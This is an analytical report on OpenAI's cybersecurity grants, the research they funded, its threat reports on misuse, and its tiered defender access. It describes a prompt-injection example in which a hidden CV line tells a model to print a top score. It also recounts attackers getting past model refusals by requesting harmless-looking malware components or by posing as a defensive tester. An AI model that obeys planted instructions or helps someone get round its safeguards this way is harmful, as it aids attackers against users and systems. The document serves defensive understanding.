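# OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program and its stance on AI and cyber risk

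## The grant program and what it funds

OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program supports work that uses artificial intelligence to defend computer systems. It opened in June 2023 with a $1 million fund, and OpenAI has since added $10 million in free use of its models. Outside the program, OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to subsidise access for water utilities, local governments and other defenders with little money. The spending is part of OpenAI's wider aims on cyber risk, which are to give defenders early access to its models, watch for misuse, and restrict the most dangerous capabilities to people it has vetted.

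Much of computer defence is a race to fix vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its configuration that could let someone break in. Attackers look for an exploit, code or a method that uses the flaw to gain access or cause harm, while defenders try to remove the flaw first with a patch, a change to the software. Security people call the attacker a threat actor, a person or group, often state-backed or criminal, that carries out attacks or deception online.

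### The 2023 design

OpenAI launched the program with three aims: to help defenders benefit from new AI "first and most", to find ways to measure what models can do in cybersecurity, and to improve discussion between the AI and cybersecurity fields. OpenAI has since come to need such measurements for its own Preparedness Framework, which sets rules for rating dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each rating requires.

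Applicants could ask for support in increments of $10,000, as cash, API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models, valued at list price) or an equivalent. OpenAI's suggested projects ranged from sorting security alerts and patching code automatically to building decoy systems that trap intruders. The program concerns break-ins, and the list does not include influence operations, which are attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Applicants had to intend their results for wide public benefit, and OpenAI would not consider offensive-security projects "at this time". OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* still includes both rules.

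OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) set light legal conditions. Grantees may spend the award only on the approved project and may not sell credits, transfer them or exchange them for cash. They keep the intellectual property in their proposals. OpenAI may use grantees' names in its publicity and, under the application form, remains free to develop or fund similar ideas on its own.

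### Where the first million went

OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) reports that the program received more than 600 applications in its first year. By March 2025, according to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), the company had reviewed more than a thousand applications and funded 28 projects, an acceptance rate of under 3%. If OpenAI spent the whole $1 million on those 28 projects, the average award was about $36,000. This is a rough estimate because neither update gives the amount of any individual grant, and some awards may have been a single $10,000 increment. OpenAI also runs a separate bug bounty, which rewards people who find flaws in the company's own systems. In the 2025 update, it raised the top bounty from $20,000 to $100,000, nearly three times the estimated average grant.

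The 2025 update also introduced microgrants, which are API credits for researchers who want to try out an idea quickly. On the application form, OpenAI now mentions "thousands of applications" in earlier rounds but gives no new count of funded projects.

Three of the eight grantees OpenAI named in 2024 work on protecting AI systems themselves. David Wagner's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, studies attacks that hide instructions in a model's input. Adam Breuer's laboratory at Dartmouth looks for ways to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data. Mithril Security built a prototype for running models inside sealed hardware, so that even administrators cannot see what users send. This is security work that any company selling access to models needs done.

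Two grantees look for flaws in ordinary systems. The company Coguard uses AI to catch software misconfiguration, and a Boston University group (Saad Ullah, Gianluca Stringhini and Ayse Coskun) works on getting language models to find and fix vulnerabilities in code. Alvaro Cardenas's group at Santa Cruz is designing agents that respond to network intruders without waiting for a human, and is comparing agents built on large general models with ones trained by trial and error. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, an individual grantee, wrote training material and free tools for students, journalists and investigators, including those who investigate atrocity crimes. The eighth grantee, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), builds agents that carry out attacks.

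### What two of the groups found

Published results are harder to trace to these grants than they should be. The strongest case for a link is the Berkeley work on prompt injection. For example, a company might ask a model to score job applicants' CVs from 1 to 10. If an applicant adds a line in tiny type telling the model to ignore its instructions and print 10, the model may well do so, because it receives the company's instruction and the applicant's text as one undivided string.

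*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposed splitting that string into two channels. Reserved markers that a user cannot type separate the instruction from the data, and a filter removes any imitation of them. The researchers then trained the model on a set of examples, half of them ordinary and half with extra instructions planted in the data, which the correct answer ignored. With both defenses in place, every hand-written attack they tried succeeded less than 2% of the time, and answer quality hardly changed. The strongest of those attacks had worked 96% of the time on the undefended Llama model, and 83% of the time when the only defense was a warning added to the instruction.

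Automated attacks succeeded more often. One method uses a second model to refine the attack over about a hundred queries, and the defence cut its success rate on Llama from 97% to 9%. Another uses the target model's gradients to search for a string that works, and it still succeeded 58% of the time. That search takes about 256,000 queries per attack, but a determined attacker can run it. Chen and colleagues do not call the defence fully secure. It suits programs that call a model in the background, since people chatting with a bot will not label which of their words are data.

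Chen and colleagues list OpenAI among nine funders but do not name the grant program. Another defence, *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025), lists one of the same National Science Foundation grant numbers and also credits OpenAI. *SecPO* (2026), which cites StruQ, credits other backers but not OpenAI. The money probably helped, but outsiders cannot tell how much. Several months after the first version of StruQ, other researchers published a scheme called the instruction hierarchy, which ranks a model's sources of instructions by authority. Chen and colleagues regard it as a generalisation of their own idea and report that OpenAI deployed it in GPT-4o mini, but they do not claim that OpenAI took it from them.

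The Boston University work is harder to trace. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) asked eight models whether each of 228 pieces of code contained a given flaw. The models often flagged patched code as still vulnerable. Renaming a function or variable, or adding a library function, could turn a right answer into a wrong one, and did so in 17% of cases for GPT-4. Red Hat and the National Science Foundation funded that study, so it is a baseline for the group's work rather than a product of the grant program.

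Two years later, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) described CVE-GENIE, a set of cooperating agents that starts from an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The system gathers the source code and any advisories, rebuilds a working copy of the vulnerable software, writes an exploit, and then writes a test to confirm that the exploit works. Critic agents reject fake results during the process. CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 per entry. More than half of those 428 had no public demonstration to copy from. An earlier team of human experts had needed over 3,600 hours to reproduce 368 Linux flaws, or nearly ten hours each.

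How the agents were arranged mattered more than the model. On 15 vulnerabilities that the full system could reproduce reliably, removing the feedback between agents cut the successes to 5, and a single agent with the same tools reproduced none. The two Boston papers shouldn't be read as before and after, because finding an unknown flaw in code is a different task from reproducing one that somebody has already described. The second paper also thanks OpenAI staff for discussions and guidance but doesn't mention a grant, so it is evidence of a working relationship but not quite of what the grant program funded.

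### Attack work in a defensive program

CVE-GENIE produces working exploits, which Ullah and colleagues intend as test cases for tools that detect and patch flaws. They included only vulnerabilities with a public patch, which they say keeps attackers from using the results. That claim seems too strong, since a patch protects only the people who have installed it. They also released the system itself, acknowledging that attackers could run it but arguing that the benefit to defenders is greater.

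Security researchers call such a capability dual use because it serves both attack and defence. MIT's project is a more direct test of the grant program's rule. OpenAI describes Stephen Moskal, Erik Hemberg and Una-May O'Reilly as automating red-teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, and trying agents on capture-the-flag exercises, where players hunt for vulnerabilities in a controlled environment.

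The group's *LLMs Killed the Script Kiddie* (2023) describes an agent in which a language model picks the next step of an intrusion and writes the command, a controller program runs it, and the model summarises the output before choosing again. The agent's goal was to copy out password files, login records or command histories. Copying out the data was the least reliable stage, because the model often tried to send it to a file server that nobody had set up. According to *AutoPentest* (2025), the group ran GPT-3.5 ten times against each of ten services on Metasploitable 2, a practice machine.

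The researchers wondered whether they had succeeded because the target was so easy. That leaves open how much uplift the model provides, meaning how much more it lets someone do than other available tools would. OpenAI does not say which of the group's papers, if any, the grant paid for, and this one appeared only four months after the program opened.

OpenAI funded people to build attack agents under a rule against offensive projects. This is consistent if "offensive" describes a project's purpose rather than its technique, since red-teaming is a defensive service that works by attacking. But then the rule screens out applicants who announce bad intentions and does little about how the methods are used after publication, which the public-benefit rule encourages. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) makes much the same point about ordinary requests. A user who asks a model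 to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could be fixing a program or planning to break into it.

### From research grants to subsidised use

That announcement, on 5 February 2026, also changed the grant program's purpose. OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits, ten times the original fund, and sought teams with a proven record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The 2023 program had mostly backed people trying to find out whether models could help with cybersecurity. OpenAI now assumes they can and is funding their use.

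OpenAI acted partly because it expected many models with strong cyber skills, including competitors' models, to be widely available soon. Some would be open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so their developers cannot monitor or withdraw them. OpenAI announced the credits together with trusted access, its practice of loosening cyber restrictions for users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

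OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 2026) named the first recipients as Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. Socket and Semgrep work on the software supply chain, meaning the outside components that programmers build into their products. Calif and Trail of Bits pair models with expert vulnerability researchers. OpenAI did not give the grant amounts or explain how the public-benefit rule applies to a company that sells security tools.

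There seems to be no public information on what the recipients fixed with the credits. Semgrep (2026) published an account the day after the announcement, too early for results, and it is mostly about the company's existing product. It mentions serious, previously unknown flaws that the product had found for customers, but doesn't attribute them to the grant. Since the program chose recipients by their record of fixing things, a count of fixes would be the obvious figure to publish.

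The largest sum is offered outside the grant program, through Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, which OpenAI announced on 3 September 2026 with its own budget and application form. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion to widen access to Daybreak, OpenAI's 2026 program of cyber models and tools for approved defenders. Priority goes to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, and the volunteers and staff who maintain open-source software. OpenAI said it was moving quickly because of what it calls the defender's window, a limited period in which defenders can use AI to close security gaps before attackers find them.

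A pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares threat intelligence among thousands of American public bodies, combines access with guided training and hands-on help. It starts with a group of public-sector and water-system defenders. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the group, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. The training matters because many of these organisations are short of staff as well as tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*.

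OpenAI had tried this on a small scale before. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help. OpenAI said teams used the support to check code, write patches and confirm the fixes while keeping water service running. It did not say how much of the offer the states and utilities used or how many flaws they fixed.

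### What a billion dollars of access costs

OpenAI says the $1 billion covers access, training, support and partnerships, but on the same page also calls it $1 billion "in subsidized Daybreak access". Help Net Security more bluntly describes it as credit toward OpenAI's own products. The difference matters because cash, credits and discounts cost the giver very different amounts.

A $10,000 cash grant costs OpenAI $10,000, and the recipient can spend it on anything from a student's salary to a rival's model. A $10,000 credit costs OpenAI only what it takes to run the models, and nothing if it goes unused. If, hypothetically, each dollar of usage at list price cost OpenAI 40 cents to serve, a fully used credit would cost it $4,000. If OpenAI instead sold the same usage at half price, the customer would pay $5,000 and OpenAI would come out $1,000 ahead. These sums change if the recipient would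 otherwise have paid full price, or if computing capacity is so short that OpenAI has to turn away a paying customer. Staff time for training is an expense either way. At the same hypothetical rate, $1 billion in credits would cost OpenAI $400 million if defenders used all of it, and OpenAI would also gain users who have learned its tools. The credits are still just as useful to a water utility that needs its code checked, but adding the $1 million, the $10 million and the $1 billion together would be misleading because they aren't all the same kind of money.

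A week after announcing the $1 billion subsidy, OpenAI introduced discounts for American governments at every level (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). It cut the licence fee from $15 per user per month to zero and halved usage prices until the end of 2028. Verified government bodies also get Daybreak Blue, the tier for common defensive work, at half price, while Daybreak Red, which has the specialised cyber models, stays at the standard price. A state agency could plausibly qualify for both the discounts and the subsidy, and OpenAI did not say whether the discounts count towards the $1 billion.

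OpenAI wants defenders to use up the money within six months, by early March 2027, which works out to about $167 million a month. Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces at launch, and they would have to use an average of $500,000 each to spend the whole sum on their own. Many of them are security companies, defence organisations and police forces, which are not the intended recipients. Meeting the target would therefore require either many new users or very heavy use by a few, and a small water company is unlikely to be a heavy user. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that filling in the form guarantees neither funding nor access.

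Halfway through the six months, there seems to be no public tally of how much of the billion has been used, or by whom. OpenAI said in September that it would extend the scheme to partner countries within weeks, and on 23 September it offered the Ukrainian government access to Daybreak to help protect hospitals, energy and other civilian systems. That access may not be subsidised, but Ukraine's national response team, which handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, would have plenty of use for it either way.

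## What OpenAI's threat reports show about misuse

OpenAI subsidises defenders partly because attackers can use the same models. Most of the public evidence on how attackers use OpenAI's models comes from the company's own threat reports, which it has published since February 2024. The reports describe accounts that OpenAI banned for hacking, scams, surveillance or influence operations.

Readers of OpenAI's threat reports can easily confuse attempted misuse, successful attacks and uplift. A criminal who asks ChatGPT for a program that secretly records what people type is attempting misuse, whether or not the model helps. If the criminal then uses such a program to steal a bank password, the attack has succeeded. The model provided uplift only if it got the criminal further than other available tools would have. OpenAI can read the requests, so its logs are good evidence of attempts. It can't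 see successful attacks, because they happen on other people's computers, and to measure uplift it would have to compare what the attacker did with what they would have managed without the model.

### Five state groups in 2024

OpenAI and its partner Microsoft published the first report as a pair of posts on 14 February 2024. In its post, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI announced that it had closed five groups' accounts. Several of the groups wanted help with phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files), and most of the other requests were mundane.

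| Group | Linked to | What it asked the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellite communications and radar imaging; basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Names of think tanks and experts; explanations of published vulnerabilities; phishing drafts; basic scripts |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran, probably the Revolutionary Guard | Phishing emails, including one aimed at prominent feminists; app and web code; ways for malware to avoid detection |
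| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; debugging and scripts; text probably meant for phishing |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translations of technical papers; public information on intelligence agencies; coding help; ways to hide a running process |

OpenAI found these accounts using leads from Microsoft, which was tracking more than 300 threat actors by their servers and online identities. Microsoft collected activity from infrastructure it already associated with the groups, and OpenAI looked for matching accounts and shut them down. This method works well for known groups on known servers, but it could easily miss a new group, or an old one that had rented new servers, so the count of five groups is a minimum.

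Microsoft also sorted model-assisted techniques into nine categories so that security companies could record them in the same terms. Its profiles of the groups use five: reconnaissance, scripting, social engineering (deceiving people to get access), vulnerability research and avoiding detection. No profile uses the other four, which are developing tools such as malware, crafting payloads (the code that does the attacker's work on a victim's machine), getting round security features such as two-factor login, and planning and equipping an operation. In early 2024, the categories closest to an actual attack mostly described misuse that Microsoft expected but had not reported.

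Microsoft recorded one refusal by the model, when Salmon Typhoon asked for code that looked malicious. Microsoft and OpenAI had found no significant attack that used the models they were monitoring.

### Where "limited, incremental" came from

OpenAI concluded from earlier tests with outside security experts that GPT-4 offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber tasks beyond publicly available tools that don't use AI. The activity of the five groups was consistent with this finding but could not have established it, because asking for help with a basic script doesn't test how much the model can do. The finding also doesn't carry over to the present, since OpenAI now rates one of its released models Critical for cyber risk.

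By October 2025, OpenAI was saying it had found no evidence that its models gave attackers novel capabilities that they could not have obtained from "multiple publicly available resources". Its 2024 baseline had explicitly excluded AI, but the new wording doesn't, and by then the public resources included rival companies' chatbots and open-weight models. If all the models improve together, each one can add almost nothing beyond what the others offer while attackers become much more capable.

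Novelty is also an odd thing to test for. A lot of hacking is limited by skilled labour, so an attacker with a tool like CVE-GENIE, the Boston University system that cheaply reproduces known vulnerabilities, would be far more dangerous without having learned any new technique.

### One malware developer's requests

*Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025), the short post that introduced OpenAI's October 2025 report, says the company had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024. It says attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster. The count covers scams, influence operations and government surveillance as well as hacking, and OpenAI gave no breakdown. Three of the seven case studies in the full report concern hacking.

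The first of the three, in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), is about a Russian-speaking developer who ran several ChatGPT accounts through proxies. The developer was working on software to steal passwords and cryptocurrency and to control other people's computers remotely. OpenAI linked the accounts to criminal groups after seeing evidence of the work in a Telegram channel for such groups.

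When the developer asked outright for an exploit or a keylogger (a program that records typing), the model refused. The developer then asked for parts instead, including code to run a program directly in memory, read the passwords and cookies that a browser stores, monitor the clipboard, disguise a program by padding it with junk instructions, and send files out through a Telegram bot. The developer returned to the same code over many conversations and got working versions of much of it.

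OpenAI argues that such outputs are not malicious in themselves. That is fair for something like a clipboard monitor, but harder to accept for some other items OpenAI lists among the developer's work, such as ways to bypass the warnings Windows shows before it runs untrusted software. OpenAI classed part of the work as payload crafting, one of the categories that Microsoft's 2024 profiles did not assign to any group. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that attackers' requests moved closer to the attack itself while OpenAI kept reporting nothing new.

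Many of the prompts required deep knowledge of Windows, so the person writing them could probably judge the pieces and put them together. A beginner who asks for a keylogger and gets a refusal may not know which pieces to ask for next, so refusals may most hinder the people who were already the least dangerous.

OpenAI disabled all the accounts and passed technical details to industry partners. It could not verify what the developer did off its platform, so it is unclear whether the software ever stole a password. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a similar case from that June. Users of Russian-language accounts debugged Windows malware with the models and hid it in a crosshair tool for gamers. OpenAI banned those accounts too.

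One of the other October cases is stronger because outside evidence links the chats to a real campaign. Someone in a Chinese-language cluster had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that reportedly also sent phishing messages. Some of the cluster's code also overlapped with malware that the security firms Volexity and Proofpoint were already tracking. OpenAI considered the operators competent but unsophisticated, since they discussed details of encryption but then used a single fixed key.

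### The 2026 reports are mostly about propaganda

OpenAI has published much less about hacking since then. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains seven cases. Four are influence operations and two are scams. In the seventh, accounts that probably belonged to people in China drafted emails to American officials and policy analysts and asked how to install face-swapping software. That could have been the first step towards espionage, but OpenAI did not report a break-in.

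In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published shorter reports on single topics. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June, describes two Chinese clusters, one posting about data centres and electricity prices and the other about American tariffs. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), from July, covers a network in Cambodia. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), from August, exposes the promoters of a supposed research institute, which had copied 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) says the October report covered a Russian front organisation in Latin America and a set of fake Iranian journalists.

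That makes 13 cases from February to October, of which nine are influence operations, three are scams and none is a hacking case. OpenAI seems to have published no new case of outsiders hacking with its models since October 2025. (OpenAI's own agents carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.) The closest case is a campaign to copy OpenAI's reasoning models, which the company blamed partly on people associated with the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. That campaign targeted OpenAI itself, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that the company offered no hard evidence for the attribution.

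The gap may exist because OpenAI's safeguards improved, because hackers moved to models that nobody monitors, or because OpenAI is holding cases back. When OpenAI released the February report, an official told reporters that the company knew of no automated attacks carried out with ChatGPT but still had several investigations open, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics*. The public record isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Public information about hacking has become scarcest in the same year that OpenAI began restricting its models' cyber skills and spending heavily on defenders.

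OpenAI still holds the "old playbooks" view, but now bases it on different evidence. In October 2026 it said that the Russian and Iranian operations closely resembled complex operations from before AI, except that AI had made some of the work easier. This view may well be right about propaganda. In the February report, OpenAI found that some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, probably because some of the accounts were more popular. But there is little reason to expect the same pattern in hacking, because exploits, unlike posts, don't need an audience.

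### What one company can see

OpenAI acknowledges some of the limits of these reports. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes the company as "only one part of the world of AI". According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, told reporters that October that investigators get "just a glimpse" of what attackers do with any one model. For instance, the Chinese-language phishing group used ChatGPT to research automation that it hoped to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI couldn't tell whether it ever did.

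An influence case from February 2026 shows that a refusal may achieve little. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. Weeks later the user asked for help editing status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI found out only because the user returned, which a hacker who switches to an open-weight model after a refusal has no reason to do.

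The reports also have a selection problem. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and it can choose only from users it has caught, who are probably the less careful ones. Its investigators look for patterns in how threat actors behave, because a single request to translate a text or fix some code could come from anyone. This method will mostly find behaviour that investigators already recognise, which could account for some of the evidence for "old playbooks".

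About five weeks after OpenAI's October 2025 report, its rival Anthropic published a case that looked very different. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a group that Anthropic identified, with "high confidence", as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate 80–90% of the work of intrusion, from reconnaissance to preparing stolen data for removal, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). It got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm running defensive tests, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies.

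This doesn't strictly contradict OpenAI, whose claim covered only the cases it had found on its own platform. The campaign could even be called an old playbook, since human spies also do reconnaissance and then steal data. But if a model can carry out most of an espionage operation and the result still counts as "no novel capability", the phrase omits the change defenders most need to know about, which is how few people an attack now takes. Anthropic's report has the same weakness as OpenAI's, because the company is describing misuse of its own product in a case it chose.

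Microsoft has a wider view than OpenAI because it follows attackers across many victims and services, not just through one chatbot's logs. Its *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) mostly supports OpenAI's account. Attackers generally used models to produce text, code or media, while people still picked the targets and decided when to strike. Microsoft had seen early experiments with agents but nothing at scale, partly because the agents were unreliable. It also described a North Korean group, Coral Sleet, that used agents to build fake company websites, set up servers and test malicious code. The group also got round a model's safeguards to create new payloads.

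These sources suggest that OpenAI was right about most misuse up to early 2026, but that a few groups had gone much further. Those groups matter disproportionately because other attackers can copy methods that work. Microsoft's assessment dates from March 2026, and models have improved a great deal since then.

### The case for publishing anyway

OpenAI can reply that it publishes to help others act, and that nobody should expect a set of case studies to measure uplift. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) gives the aim as helping its industry and wider society identify and avoid such threats. There is good evidence that this works. OpenAI recognised from Anthropic's reporting that an influence operation on Claude was linked to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. The investigation into the Cambodian scam network began with a lead from WhatsApp, and OpenAI then passed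 further signals to other companies and the authorities. Neither company can do much alone, because a messaging service can see whom scammers contact, while OpenAI can see them drafting the messages.

Much of this exchange happens in private, though, and would presumably continue without public reports. The reports are most useful to people outside that circle, such as small security firms, journalists and the targets themselves, but attackers can learn from them too. Microsoft advises defenders to look for emoji and chatty comments in malicious code as signs that a model wrote it, and malware developers can read that advice too. One scam network in OpenAI's October 2025 report had already asked ChatGPT to remove em dashes from its text, apparently because people online had started to treat them as a sign of AI writing.

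## Security tools and restricted access for defenders

The request "find vulnerabilities in my code" has the same answer whether a program's maintainer or an intruder makes it. Since February 2026, OpenAI has judged both the request and the person making it when deciding whether to answer.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as a request to steal passwords, and uses automated filters called classifiers to look for signs of suspicious cyber activity. These safeguards don't require users to verify their identity. But legitimate security work often involves attack code, so the filters also block some defenders, and OpenAI concedes that such restrictions have "historically created friction for good-faith work". The filters also miss some attackers, such as the Russian-speaking malware developer who asked for harmless-looking components.

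OpenAI uses trusted access to vet users. An identity check gives it someone to hold responsible, but doesn't show that the user owns the server they want to test. A criminal may have valid identification, someone may steal an approved account, and an honest defender may not have applied in time.

OpenAI's own security tools avoid part of the problem because they work on code that the customer connects, and an outsider can't usually connect a company's private code. (Open-source code is different, since anyone can copy it.)

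### From Aardvark to Codex Security

In October 2025, OpenAI announced Aardvark, an agent built on GPT-5 that searches a customer's code for flaws and drafts fixes. It reads the code and writes tests, much as a human researcher would, whereas many older tools feed a program random input or check its components against a list of known vulnerable ones. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the agent works in four stages.

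Aardvark first reads the whole codebase and writes a threat model, which describes what the software needs to protect and how it is designed to do so. For the shop, this might include a rule that customers can't see one another's orders. Aardvark then scans each change programmers make, and when first connected it also scans past changes. Suppose a programmer adds a page that looks up an order by its number but forgets to check who is asking. Aardvark compares the change with the rest of the code and the threat model, and flags the missing check. It then runs the software in a sandbox, an isolated environment where tests can do no damage, and tries to open another customer's order. If that works, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes a patch, Aardvark scans the patch, and a person decides whether to use it.

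OpenAI reported that Aardvark found 92% of the vulnerabilities in a set of "golden" test repositories, which contained both known flaws and planted ones. OpenAI didn't publish how many flaws there were, how it chose them, or how many false alarms Aardvark raised. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and if the known flaws were public, GPT-5's training data may have included descriptions of them.

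The missing false-alarm rate matters most because most code changes are fine. OpenAI found that about 1.2% of changes introduce bugs. Suppose all of those bugs were vulnerabilities, and a tool caught 92% of them but also flagged 5% of the clean changes (an invented figure). In 10,000 changes, it would catch 110 of the 120 vulnerabilities and raise 494 false alarms, so more than four in five warnings would be wrong. The sandbox test is meant to remove these false alarms before a person reads them.

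By launch, ten of the flaws that Aardvark had found in open-source projects were listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. This shows that the tool could find real flaws, but not how often its findings were correct.

In March 2026, OpenAI renamed the tool Codex Security and released it to several groups of paying ChatGPT customers. Users could now edit the threat model and correct the tool's severity ratings, and the tool takes these changes into account in later scans. OpenAI said that false positives had fallen by more than half during the trial and that findings with exaggerated severity had fallen by more than 90%. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a false positive rate that fell from 80% to 40% would still make the tool annoying to use.

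In 30 days, the trial version scanned more than 1.2 million changes and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, together about one for every hundred changes. OpenAI took the rarity of critical findings as a sign that the tool wasn't wasting reviewers' time. This is weak evidence, because a tool that missed most flaws would also report few. The number of catalogue entries had risen to fourteen, two of which others had also reported.

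OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that by 22 June, Codex Security had scanned over 30 million changes in more than 30,000 codebases. It also reports that people had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and that the system had automatically counted over 500,000 as fixed. The smaller number is safer to rely on, because OpenAI doesn't explain the automatic count, and a finding could disappear because somebody deleted the code.

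A better test is whether the people who maintain the software accept a patch. In Patch the Planet, a project run with the security firm Trail of Bits, experts check the findings and patches before sending them to open-source maintainers. The maintainers had accepted 458 of 661 patches, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* product page. Some of the others may still be waiting for review.

### The Defense Factory

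OpenAI also uses these tools on its own systems. In a sprint it described in early September 2026, more than 250 people looked for vulnerabilities across over 100 service areas and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. The sprint grew into a continuous process that OpenAI calls a Defense Factory. Agents list the company's systems, search them for flaws, try to reproduce each flaw, find the team responsible, and prepare and test a patch. People review the important changes.

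OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* has much more useful figures on false alarms than the product announcements do. About 37% of findings were duplicates, and agents reproduced only 19.5% of findings in running software. After that check, the false-positive rate was 0.81%, but this low rate depended on the laborious step of rebuilding a service and trying the attack. Some findings that agents didn't reproduce may have been real, since a test can also fail because the copy of the service is missing a part.

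Codex wrote all the patches, and OpenAI rolled back 0.53% of them. Follow-up checks also found patches that programmers had added to the code but that weren't yet running everywhere.

OpenAI offers the process as a model for other organisations. But OpenAI had its own source code, its newest models and 250 people, and a town's water utility may have none of these.

### Trusted access becomes a set of tiers

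When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and a small number of organisations could get more permissive models by invitation. Approved users still had to follow OpenAI's rules against stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission.

On 14 April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with the new model initially limited to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. A week later, OpenAI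 demonstrated the model to about 50 federal cyber defenders in Washington, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to test its cyber skills and safeguards. Neither seems to have published results for that model, but the British institute has published scores for OpenAI's general models. GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% of the institute's expert-level tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 71.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). These scores measure skill, so they can't show whether GPT-5.4-Cyber's safeguards hold, which is the more pressing question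 because that model was trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan published on 29 April, made trusted access part of a wider policy. The plan's five parts are:

- wider access to AI for defenders
- coordination between government and industry
- tighter security around the strongest cyber capabilities
- continued visibility into, and control over, how people use the models
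- help for users to protect themselves

OpenAI promised to extend trusted access to governments "at every level", including public health and emergency management, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. A case in July later showed that wider access can conflict with continued visibility.

At first, the restricted models differed from the ordinary ones mainly in refusing fewer requests. OpenAI trained the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber primarily to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and didn't expect it to be much more capable, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). With the full version in June, OpenAI also began reserving greater capability for approved users. That version scored 39.5% on a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5.

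In August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers above ordinary use, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. As OpenAI now describes them in its help pages, they work like this:

| Tier | Who can use it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | Code review, threat modelling and patching, with normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches; the newest models keep their normal safeguards |
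| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, after a separate and stricter check | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals for authorised break-in tests, exploit development and vulnerability research |

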